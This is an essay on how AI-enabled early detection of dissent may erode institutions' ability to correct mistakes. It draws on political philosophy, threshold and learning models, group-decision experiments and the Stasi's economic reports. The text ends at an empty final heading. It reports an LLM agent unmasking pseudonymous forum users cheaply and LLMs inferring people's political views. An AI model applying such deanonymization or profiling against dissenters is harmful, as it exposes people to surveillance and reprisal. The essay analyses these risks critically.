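# Keeping Societies Able to Correct Their Mistakes When AI Detects Dissent Early

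## How disagreement corrects mistakes, and what cheap detection changes

Governments, companies and other institutions regularly adopt policies that turn out to be wrong, and they often find out because somebody objects. An employee, a scientist or a group of residents notices a fault, complains, gathers support and eventually gets a hearing. Philosophers have cited this process in defence of free speech since at least the nineteenth century, and organisational researchers have studied a version of it inside firms. The process has always had some protection because finding objectors early was so laborious. A police force or a personnel department could watch a few known troublemakers, but it didn't have enough staff to read what everybody wrote or work out who was behind an anonymous account. Artificial intelligence has greatly reduced the labour that both tasks require.

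*Dissent* here means open or private disagreement with a policy, rule or prevailing belief, including lawful protest, criticism and internal objection. *Legitimate dissent* is dissent without violence or credible threats of it, though people disagree about whether some acts, such as blockading a road or leaking secret documents, are legitimate. *Error correction* is the process by which an institution learns that a policy or belief is wrong and changes it. *Early detection* means identifying opposition, or people likely to join it, before it is organised or publicly visible.

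Early detection may lead even a well-meaning institution to silence the people who would have shown it to be wrong. Officials who sincerely believe that their policy saves lives, for example, may see an early objector as a misinformed person who could mislead others, and want to act before the objection spreads. But nobody yet knows whether the objector is right, and the officials' confidence can't settle the question, because officials with bad policies are often just as confident. Neither good intentions nor a detection system can provide the missing information. The system can identify who disagrees but not who is right, so the institution still needs objectors to find its mistakes.

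An institution that detects dissent early can choose to change the policy or manage the dissenter. AI makes it much easier to manage the dissenter, but does far less to make admitting a mistake easier. Still, much dissent is mistaken, and an institution that stopped to hear every objection would get nothing done. Some dissent precedes violence, and the public wants police to spot attacks in preparation. An institution that learns of discontent early can also fix the fault before anyone has to march, and some channels exist for that purpose.

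### From a noticed fault to a changed policy

Correction usually takes five steps. Someone notices a fault, says so, finds others who have seen the same thing, and reaches a person with the power to decide; then the policy changes. Many faults are noticed but go no further. *Organizational Learning II* (Argyris and Schön, 1996) gives the example of a welfare agency that keeps sorting its clients into categories such as "single parents" and "dysfunctional families" although its social workers know that the categories miss critical facts. The agency has not learned what its social workers know, because on Argyris and Schön's account an organisation learns only when its members inquire into a problem on its behalf and the result changes how it operates. They add that once a mistake becomes "too big to admit", an organisation may persist in a course that every member thinks foolhardy.

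Suppose one of those social workers complains about the categories on a staff forum, and software flags the post to a manager within the hour. The manager can discipline her, which stops her from speaking again. A friendly word about her career prospects may work as well, and it leaves no record. The manager can also leave her alone and delete the post, so that colleagues who would have agreed never find her. Or the manager can thank her and reclassify the one client she was upset about, which satisfies her but leaves the next thousand clients to go into the wrong category. Meanwhile, colleagues who realize that somebody reads the forum stop posting there, so their criticism never appears even if the manager deletes nothing.

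The damage is greatest at the point where objectors find one another. A director who hears one complaint in a thousand cases can reasonably put it down to a bad day. Twenty complaints about the same category, from people who haven't spoken to each other, are a pattern. If managers settle the twenty one at a time, neither the social workers nor the director ever sees the pattern, even though the agency's own software has recorded every piece of it. (Formal models of how people wait for others before they speak or act make this point more exactly.)

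Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), describe the same process at the scale of a state. They treat institutions as a loop in which citizens send in demands through votes, petitions, lawsuits and protests, officials process them, and the public learns the outcome in a form clear enough to contest. Governance works when these demands affect what officials decide. Early detection breaks the loop by stopping demands before they reach officials. Their own concern about input is mostly the opposite, that AI-written submissions will give agencies more text than they can read. But the two problems are connected, because an agency with too many machine-written complaints has a good reason to install a filter, and the filter will then decide whose complaints a person reads.

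### Why officials cannot sort the objectors themselves

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He considered the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may also stop opinions they honestly think dangerous. Mill answered that presuming an opinion true because critics have had every chance to refute it and failed is very different from assuming it true in order to deny them that chance. On this view, confidence in an opinion is justified only while people are free to challenge it. Mill's argument implies that when a government uses early detection to suppress dissent, officials who see no opposition to a policy can no longer tell whether there is none or whether their own system removed it. They will probably feel surer of the policy just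 when they have less reason to be.

Mill wrote that whether an opinion is useful or harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs open discussion as much as the opinion itself. He also doubted rules of tone, since people under attack tend to find any attack intemperate if it is forceful and hard to answer. So an institution that filters opinions for harm or incivility, and claims not to judge their truth, still relies on someone's fallible judgement.

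Mill is less convincing on dissent that is plainly wrong. He thought even this dissent was valuable, because people who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the grounds for it. That may be so, but he gives no way to weigh this benefit against the harm a false belief does while it spreads. He also asserts that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument" without testing this against history.

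Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, applied the argument to policy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal" reform, in which reformers change one thing at a time, compare the result with the aim, and keep each mistake small enough to undo. The method needs people who will complain when the result is bad. Popper thought even a benevolent dictator would have trouble finding out whether well-meant measures worked, because authoritarian rule discourages the criticism that would reveal it. He expected planners who want to rebuild a whole society to have even more trouble. Their project inconveniences so many people that they must learn to ignore complaints, and in suppressing unreasonable complaints they will also suppress reasonable ones.

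Popper's argument implies that if officials detect and settle dissent early, they will keep reforming without knowing which reforms failed. They can still use statistics, surveys and trials, which work well for effects that somebody thought to measure, but they learn about other effects from complaints.

### What happens to the information that still gets through

In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) used a thermostat to explain the limits of monitoring. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on and off to hold that temperature. This is single-loop learning, which means adjusting actions to meet a fixed goal. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting. Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it, and that their information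 systems are designed for single-loop learning.

A system for detecting dissent fits this description closely. Its owners set a goal, such as calm streets or compliance with a rule. The system registers dissent as a departure from that goal, and the owners respond by bringing the measured dissent back down. The system registers an objection to the goal itself in the same way as a failure to meet it. The theory therefore predicts that early detection will help an institution carry out its policy more smoothly but make it less likely to notice that the policy is bad.

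Argyris also expected close monitoring to make its own data less reliable. The top managers of a large newspaper, who were competing bitterly, told him that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. A year after they got both, certain errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the new system. The managers who had objected most loudly to working on the rivalry itself now admitted that the system had not reduced it. More generally, people who feel that monitoring treats them unjustly withhold information or send falsified figures upward. Those at the top then demand a more complete and tamper-proof system, which causes more resentment. He mentions cases in which employees watched a system produce errors and let the costs rise. People could respond to monitoring by a state in the same way, but his evidence comes from case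 studies, mainly of management, so it gives little indication of how strong the effect would be there.

They can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of reacting to an organisation in decline. Exit means going elsewhere, as when customers stop buying, members resign or citizens emigrate. Voice means staying and complaining. Exit shows managers that something is wrong, while voice can also tell them what it is. Hirschman found that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality would complain most effectively but are often the first to go. Early detection makes voice riskier. His theory predicts that people with somewhere to go will leave without explaining why and that the others will keep quiet. Managers may well mistake the quiet for improvement. Some rulers have wanted this quiet, and Hirschman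 noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their critics to go into exile.

What about those who stay and keep quiet? Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model around what he calls preference falsification: publicly expressing a view one doesn't privately hold, because the true one is costly to show. Put the government's position at 0 and the opposition's at 1. A person with private preference *x* chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

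*V = R(y) + N(y, x)*

where *R* is the reputational payoff from taking that side in public, which grows with the number of people already on it, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The effect on policy doesn't appear in the formula, since one person is too few to change it. So a government may enjoy unanimous public support while a large part of the population privately wants it gone. In one of Kuran's illustrations public opposition stands at zero, and it falls back to zero whenever people expect it to reach anything less than 20 per cent. Once they expect more than that, it runs all the way to 100.

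When early detection leads to punishment, people have less to gain from siding with the opposition. More of them misrepresent their views, public calm becomes worse evidence of private opinion, and the error persists until it comes out all at once. Kuran points out that specialised police watched virtually every segment of the French population before 1789, yet Louis XVI did not foresee the revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran chose these revolutions because they had surprised everyone, so they show that watchful governments with every reason to judge public opinion correctly can still get it wrong, but not how often this happens.

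His account also suggests why such a government may be unable to start correcting itself even if it wants to. The French and Iranian revolutions both followed a loosening of repression, which let people discover how many others agreed with them. A ruler who understands this has a reason to keep repression tight.

The best reason to doubt that Kuran's theory applies to AI is that his rulers saw only what people did in public. Software that reads private messages might reveal private opinion directly, but only if people keep writing what they think. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), expected that people who know they are constantly watched would conform and censor themselves. A government that read everything and never acted against anyone for what they wrote might learn a lot, if it could convince its citizens that it would only read.

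### What AI adds to older surveillance

Surveillance used to require a lot of human labour. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that during the Vietnam War, a US Army programme that monitored civil rights organisations and anti-war demonstrators used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. Digital collection later produced far more material, but analysts still had to sort it into categories, and their tools mostly linked databases by shared identifiers such as names or telephone numbers.

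Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can extract facts from unprocessed reports, transcripts and posts, and infer a writer's political leanings from text that never mentions them. As Just Security points out, this lets an analyst start with an opinion and search the data for people who hold it, or who are likely to turn up at a protest, rather than start with a suspect and collect records. This is early detection in the strict sense, because the people on the resulting list may not have done anything yet, or met each other.

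Models can also identify the people behind pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what each person had written. It correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to answer in nearly all the others. Each profile cost between one and four dollars, so 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000 at that rate. A human agent's file on a protester held much more than a name, but a name is enough to arrange a visit or a phone call.

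People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate would probably be lower against people who are. They also tried interview transcripts from which the publisher had redacted identifying details, and judged that the agent had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists. In another test, they matched two halves of the same Reddit user's history and extrapolated, coarsely by their own account, that about 35 per cent of users could still be found among a million candidates, with nine in ten matches correct.

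A skilled investigator can already do nearly all of this, as the same researchers stress, but AI makes it cheaper. *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) suggests that AI agents could also give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts. The lower cost matters most for people nobody has heard of. When an investigation took days of skilled work, a security service saved it for leaders and others it already thought important, and the first person to complain about something was safe because they seemed unimportant. When an investigation costs a few dollars, the service has reason to check that person too.

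Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected significant differences between kinds of regime. One of these features was weak compliance by users, which left human oversight with no effect. They compared how people designed and ran the systems, so their findings don't show that all six suppressed dissent to a similar degree. Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) that AI surveillance at scale will also chill social progress.

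The systems also make mistakes, and the people using them have reason to let the mistakes stand. One study that Just Security cites found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were right by between 20 and 60 per cent. An analyst who ignores a flag that turns out to matter can expect blame, but may face no consequences for acting on a false one. The person wrongly flagged may be put on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge, or be questioned at home by an officer about a post that somebody else wrote. That person will probably be more careful about what they write afterwards, and so will anyone they tell.

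## Models and experiments on groups that lose their dissenters

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how one person who stops speaking up can decide whether a movement happens. He gave each person a joining threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Somebody with threshold 0 acts alone, while somebody with threshold 40 waits until 40 others have started. His running example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture.

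Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 starts, which is enough for the person at 1 to join, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person at 0 is removed, nobody joins, because the person at 1 is waiting for somebody to start, the person at 2 is waiting for two people, and so on. The other 99 have the same views as before and would all have joined, but anybody looking at the square would conclude that they were content.

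Granovetter wrote the process as

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

where *r(t)* is the share of the crowd acting at time *t* and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The movement stops growing when *F(r) = r*. In this crowd each step depends on exactly one person, so any gap stops the chain. Without the person at 40, it ends with 40 people. In Granovetter's own example, the person at 1 becomes a second person at 2, and the result is a single rioter. He imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, though the two crowds are almost identical.

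Suppose instead that there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. If the police remove one of the two starters, the other still acts, which brings in both people at threshold 1. The number acting goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and finally 99. The police have to remove both starters to keep this square quiet.

That comparison is a little unfair because the people in the paired crowd are also keener to join, with an average threshold of 24.5 compared with 49.5 in the original crowd. But the result doesn't depend on keenness. If only the most reluctant of the original 100 people, whose threshold is 99, becomes another starter, the average threshold falls by about one, yet the police can remove any one person and the other 99 will still join.

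A society is more likely to hear an objection if several people could raise it independently, so that whatever stops one of them doesn't stop the rest. If a security service has a 90 per cent chance of finding each person, it has an 81 per cent chance of finding both if there are two, but only a 35 per cent chance of finding all of them if there are ten. These figures assume that each search is separate. If all ten people post on the same forum and one program reads it, the chance of finding all ten may be almost as high as the chance of finding one.

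Surveillance can also stop a movement without removing anybody. Granovetter assumed that joining gets safer as a crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular member. Software that can identify everyone present takes away some of that safety, so people will wait until more others have joined. If every threshold in these crowds rises by one, nobody will act first. Arrests could also make people angry enough to act sooner. The model takes thresholds as given, so it can't predict which will happen.

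The chain of 100 is unusually fragile. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the most common result for that chain was one rioter. But Granovetter found equally abrupt changes with a bell curve of thresholds averaging 25. As he widened the spread of thresholds, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

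This model works the same way whether or not the crowd is right, so removing a starter can prevent a lynching as easily as it prevents a justified strike. A model can show how silence affects a group's knowledge only if it includes a fact that the group can get wrong.

### Learning from people who have not yet conformed

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisational theorist James March modelled how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. For every fact, each of 50 people believes 1 or −1, or has no opinion, recorded as 0. The organisation has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In every period, each person who differs from the code on some fact adopts the official view with probability *p₁*, the rate of socialisation. In the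 same period, the code moves towards the majority view among those people who are right about more facts than it is, at a speed that depends on *p₂*. Nobody observes reality directly. Eventually the people and the code agree about everything, and from then on no belief changes, whether true or false.

March ran the simulation 80 times with each combination of settings. When people conformed more slowly, the organisation ended up knowing more. It did best by far when its code of official beliefs learned quickly from people who conformed slowly. A recruit who adopts the code immediately usually benefits, because the code is right more often than the average individual. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, so that recruit can no longer help correct it.

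Suppose five people have more accurate beliefs overall than the code contains, and on one fact four of them think the code is wrong while the fifth agrees with it. Under March's rule the code stays as it is with probability *(1 − p₂)ᵏ*, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. Here *k* is 3, so if *p₂* is 0.5 the code has an 87.5 per cent chance of changing in that period. If two of the four have already come to agree with the code, the majority supports it by three to two and it doesn't change.

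March also tried mixing people who conformed quickly (*p₁* = 0.9) with people who conformed slowly (*p₁* = 0.1). For any given average rate, the mixed population ended up knowing more than one in which everyone conformed at the same speed. The fast conformers got most of the benefit, though the slow ones had contributed most of the extra knowledge. So nobody has a selfish reason to be slow, and an organisation can easily end up with too few slow conformers.

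Agreement becomes more dangerous when the world changes. In March's simulation, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. With a fixed staff, the code improved for a while and then got worse until it was no better than guessing. Replacing a random tenth of the staff each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, and helped only because their beliefs were different. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a little turnover offsets the harm of rapid conformity. March warned that the benefit would shrink if the organisation chose recruits who already agreed with the code. An employer might do this by screening applicants' old posts.

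Treating early detection as a rise in *p₁* is an interpretation, since March wasn't writing about surveillance, and it fits imperfectly. The people in his model sincerely change their minds, whereas a frightened critic may only pretend to (Kuran's preference falsification) and could still speak up later. The code in his model also learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, and officials have no list of who those people are.

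Detection could also raise *p₂* if managers read objections to learn from them. In March's simulations, a higher *p₂* made the code's final beliefs more accurate when people conformed slowly, but less accurate when they conformed quickly. This suggests that a manager who studies every complaint and also quickly gets each complainer to conform may do worse than one who does both slowly.

### Whether critics do better apart

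A well-known result in the philosophy of science suggests that keeping people apart might help if quick agreement is the danger. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes four imaginary medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only two of them test the new one. Both get discouraging results, of a kind they would see 40 per cent of the time if the new treatment were better and 60 per cent if it were worse.

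If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again and the mistake becomes permanent. Two such results in a row occur 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer.

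Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with other settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the ring's advantage was mostly confined to hard problems. Zollman's two treatments had been almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. In groups of ten, raising the better rate to 51 per cent cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5 per cent eliminated it. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group only 20. Sharing less helps when there are few researchers, little data and little difference between the options, but otherwise it mainly wastes time.

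Even where Zollman's result holds, it doesn't support a government that separates its critics. His isolated researchers keep testing the treatment they believe in, whereas a government that detects and punishes critics stops the testing. *Conformity in Scientific Networks (2023)* comes closer to that situation, because its simulated scientists prefer to act as their neighbours do, even against their own beliefs. This preference generally made the community worse at reaching an accurate consensus, and sometimes left it permanently divided.

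In these models, groups need somebody to keep trying the unpopular option for long enough. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this need for temporary diversity held in all the models they discussed, unlike the advantage of the ring. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known methods for helping teams are effective for the same reason. Real people can get the benefit without staying apart. In an experiment Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, groups whose members saw one another's solutions only every third round seemed to benefit both from exploring alone and from then copying what worked.

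### What a mistaken objector contributes

Simulated people follow their programmer's rules, so it helps to see what happens when real people disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked three-person groups of students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student's sheet listed only some of these points, with three for and three against C, and four for and two against each rival. The group could identify C as the best only by combining its members' information.

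The researchers asked for each student's own choice before the discussion and used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed. The results for 135 groups were:

| Group before discussion | Groups choosing C |
|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

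Groups of students in which everybody was wrong did better if their wrong answers differed. An institution could therefore lose something even if its early-detection system silenced only people who were mistaken. Disagreement made the students discuss more of the available information (71 per cent, against 54 per cent in groups that agreed) and spend longer on it (about 26 minutes instead of 15). Members of one unanimous group named their favourite and ended the discussion without exchanging any information. Having a single dissenter helped a group about as much as a three-way split did.

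No group in this experiment lost a member, but in real life, silencing an objector also removes their information. The pilot case shows how much that could matter. With all three students' sheets, C has four more good points than bad, while each rival has two more bad points than good. Without one student's sheet, C has only two more good points than bad, and each rival has equal numbers of both. C is still the best candidate, but the group could miss this much more easily.

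The evidence that wrong dissent helps is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between 7 and 26 per cent barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.044). The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, because they couldn't control who would prefer C. Students who picked C from a misleading sheet may simply have been better judges.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that in a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus, groups given conflicting information chose correctly 12 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for groups whose information pointed the same way. However, the conflicting information had not reliably made members disagree. In a 2002 experiment by several members of Schulz-Hardt's team, groups with one dissenter chose correctly only 5 per cent of the time. Groups in which all three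 members disagreed were right 50 per cent of the time, but one member of each had favoured the right answer from the start.

A later experiment supports part of the explanation. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues compared four conditions, each with 12 groups of four students. They found that dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives. Combining those perspectives was a separate problem, and having groups stop and recapitulate their discussion step by step helped with it. Thinking in a more complex way isn't the same as deciding correctly, so this experiment doesn't replicate the pilot result.

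### Assigned dissenters, human and artificial

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an institution could silence its real critics and replace them with someone appointed to argue the other side, even if disagreement is useful when it is wrong. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people separated by partitions used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Almost everything they read was scripted. Some participants met a dissenter who seemed to sincerely favour a much higher payment. Others read the same arguments from someone whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Those who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

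Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy in groups of four that discussed a management problem over eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same comments in every condition, either as a sincere dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her part, and one known to believe it. Afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe her part did no better than the other two, though she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to speak. Nemeth suspects that people engage differently with a role-player because they know they can't change her mind.

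Other researchers rate devil's advocates more highly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that the technique improves group decisions, and McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, assume that it does. The conflict arises partly because researchers measured different things. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that individuals wrote down, which may improve without the group making better decisions.

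Real and contrived dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment (2009)* reports an experiment in which groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a more serious exercise, in which someone spends several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. She thinks this comes about as close to real dissent as a procedure can.

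Researchers have begun using AI to voice dissent. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a language model that presents less powerful members' opinions to the group as its own, so that nobody knows who disagreed. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power, and looked at whether people felt safe, expressed their opinions and were satisfied. Those results don't establish whether the groups got the answer right.

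Nemeth's results give some reason to expect that people will discount a machine's objections, since nobody supposes that a machine believes what it argues and has the courage to say so. An AI devil's advocate also can't supply information that only an absent employee had. A system that passes on real people's objections avoids that problem but creates others. If five people make the same complaint and the system presents it once, the group can't tell that five people made it. The system also has to receive the complaints before it can disguise who made them, so anyone who can read its logs can identify the dissenters.

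### From 100 people to a society

Rosenstock and colleagues think models like these are most useful for identifying things that might happen in real communities. They describe the match between model and world as "loose at best", and put more trust in results that hold when the assumptions change. By that standard, the claim that a group needs some lasting disagreement to learn is fairly strong, because March's model and the network models support it in different ways. The claim that removing one person will stop a movement is weak as a forecast, because it fails if even one other person is ready to start the movement.

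A movement also has more than one chance to start. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of those crowds contain no starter, meaning nobody with threshold 0. Another 14 per cent have one starter but nobody at threshold 1. So in more than half of the crowds at most one person acts, though the city is full of people who would join. But if each gathering has even a 10 per cent chance of growing large, ten gatherings have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one large one. A police force that can watch only a few gatherings will therefore tend to delay a movement rather than prevent it. One that can watch them all has a much better chance of preventing it.

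The experiments don't test the effects of fear. The students in the pilot study received nine euros for about 100 minutes, knew that a correct answer existed, and could disagree without risking a job or a visit from the police. Many political disputes have no correct answer because people disagree about what a policy should achieve, and a model with 30 true-or-false facts can't represent such disputes. None of this work can establish how people react when they learn that someone has been punished for objecting, or whether officials who hear an objection will act on it, so evidence on both questions has to come from real governments.

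## East Germany: a state that knew its problems and did not correct them

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), watched its people closely but was bad at correcting its mistakes, which suggests that secret surveillance cannot replace open disagreement. The state suppressed opposition to the ruling Socialist Unity Party, while its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, collected the complaints that people couldn't make in public. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes the Stasi's surveillance network as one of the densest of all time. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, or roughly one informer for every 120 East Germans. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

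From the mid-1970s, the Stasi tried to watch the whole cultural scene so that it could stop criticism before it developed, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Weitere Hinweise auf Reaktionen der Bevölkerung zur Erklärung des Politbüros*, an annotated document from the Stasi archive. Stasi officers could do less to famous writers than to unknown young ones, who had no influential backers and lived in places that Western journalists ignored. A 1976 guideline set out methods of *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", in which officers spread rumours about their targets, damaged their reputations, sent anonymous letters and made members of a group suspect one another.

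*The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert 2022) compared East German counties between 1984 and 1988. Where the Stasi had more spies per monitored person, it imprisoned fewer people for political reasons and relied more on decomposition. The Stasi had more spies where there was more opposition, so Steinert divided the number of spies by the number of monitored people to account for this. He argues that good information let officers leave harmless people alone and harass real opponents quietly. If he is right, a fall in the number of political prisoners can be a sign of better detection rather than greater tolerance. Decomposition also hides the victim's objection, because there is no trial where other people could learn about it.

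### Officials who could be frank only with the secret police

The Stasi also gathered information about failing policies. *Staatssicherheit und Wirtschaftskrise* (Malycha, 2014) traces its warnings about the economy through Stasi files. Main Department XVIII, the economic branch, had more than 600 staff under Alfred Kleine. They received drafts of the annual and five-year plans and checked whether the targets were realistic. The official statistics misreported how far each ministry had met its targets, and the staff also worked out the real figures.

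Ministers, heads of state enterprises and Gerhard Schürer, the chairman of the State Planning Commission, confided in the Stasi. According to Malycha, they couldn't tell the plain truth anywhere else, and they apparently hoped the Stasi would help change economic policy. In June 1979 one of Kleine's officers reported that senior officials were carrying out instructions against their better judgement, out of party discipline or fear of losing their posts.

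In October 1980 Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, asked Kleine for a full study of the economy. Kleine's team consulted experts in the planning commission, the ministries, the state bank and the large enterprises, and he delivered the study six weeks later. The team traced many of the problems to the party's central departments, which had taken over decisions that belonged to the ministers. They recommended giving the ministers full authority again, and they blamed Günter Mittag, the party secretary for the economy, by name. Malycha couldn't establish where the study went after it reached Mielke, but the ministry didn't usually show internal analyses to members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

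As one might expect from a security service, the study also had the weakness of treating one possible correction mainly as a threat to public order. Schürer had repeatedly proposed raising consumer prices, including for food and housing. Kleine's team argued strongly for stable prices because they expected unjustified increases to cause hoarding and unrest, and they were probably right about the unrest.

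### The second study and the missing alternative

By January 1982 Kleine had also reported that, shortly before each Leipzig trade fair, the directors of the big state enterprises "spontaneously" pledged higher output, although they thought the pledges completely unrealistic. This is Kuran's preference falsification at the top of the state, and it produced false information about the economy as well as about opinion. Mielke told Kleine that the situation was dangerous and that not everyone took it seriously. Malycha thinks Mielke meant Erich Honecker, the party leader since 1971, who regarded such reports as exaggeration and scaremongering.

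Mielke commissioned a second study, which Kleine finished on 25 January. On 2 February Mielke's deputy, Rudi Mittig, told Kleine what to take out, and a new version followed six days later.

| 25 January 1982 | 8 February 1982 |
|---|---|
| Detailed figures on foreign debt since 1971 | No figures |
| Mittag and his economic commission at fault | No mention of either |
| Officials resigned and indifferent | No mention of their mood |
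| Trade with the West a source of dependence | Trade with the West a good thing |
| Causes mainly inside the GDR | New passages on the crisis of capitalism |

The new version implied that the economy could be managed if everyone carried out the party's decisions more effectively. In Argyris's terms, Mittig had removed the double-loop criticism and left only single-loop advice. Malycha couldn't find out who received even this version. Kleine's department never produced a comparable study again.

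Correction had already broken down before Mittig started cutting. Officials had noticed the faults and described them, but only in confidence, and the members of Kleine's working group had to keep absolutely silent. A deputy minister who thought the plan hopeless had no safe way to find out how many colleagues had told the Stasi the same thing. The officials couldn't go to Honecker together, and Mielke alone decided what the party leaders would see. He often sent economic reports to Mittag, whom Kleine's analysts blamed for the economy's problems, and to one other Politburo member, but not to Honecker.

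Honecker knew about East Germany's economic problems. Malycha found that Schürer and the planning commission gave Honecker's inner circle exact figures on the foreign debt and the real state of the plan. Its members spoke fairly openly among themselves about the failure of funding social benefits with credit. But they lacked a policy they could adopt. Cutting social benefits to pay for modern industry would have put the passive loyalty of most of the population at risk. In January 1982, Kleine proposed giving up trade with the West and relying on the Soviet Union, which was itself in a severe economic crisis.

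Open opponents might have helped East Germany correct its problems. Besides reporting faults, opponents can work out another policy in public, find people who will accept the sacrifices it requires, and offer to replace the leaders responsible. The Stasi could do none of this, however accurate its files were. The East German case can't prove that open debate would have saved the economy, though. The GDR may have had no painless remedy left by 1982, and its leaders had good reason to fear that free debate would remove them from power.

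That fear also limits how far the case applies to well-meaning institutions. The party had never won power in a free election, and it ordered border guards to shoot people who tried to leave. A government that voters can remove has a stronger reason to act on bad news. Even so, Kleine and many of his sources seem to have sincerely wanted to rescue the state they served, and their criticism still didn't get past Mittig.

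### What the leadership read in 1989

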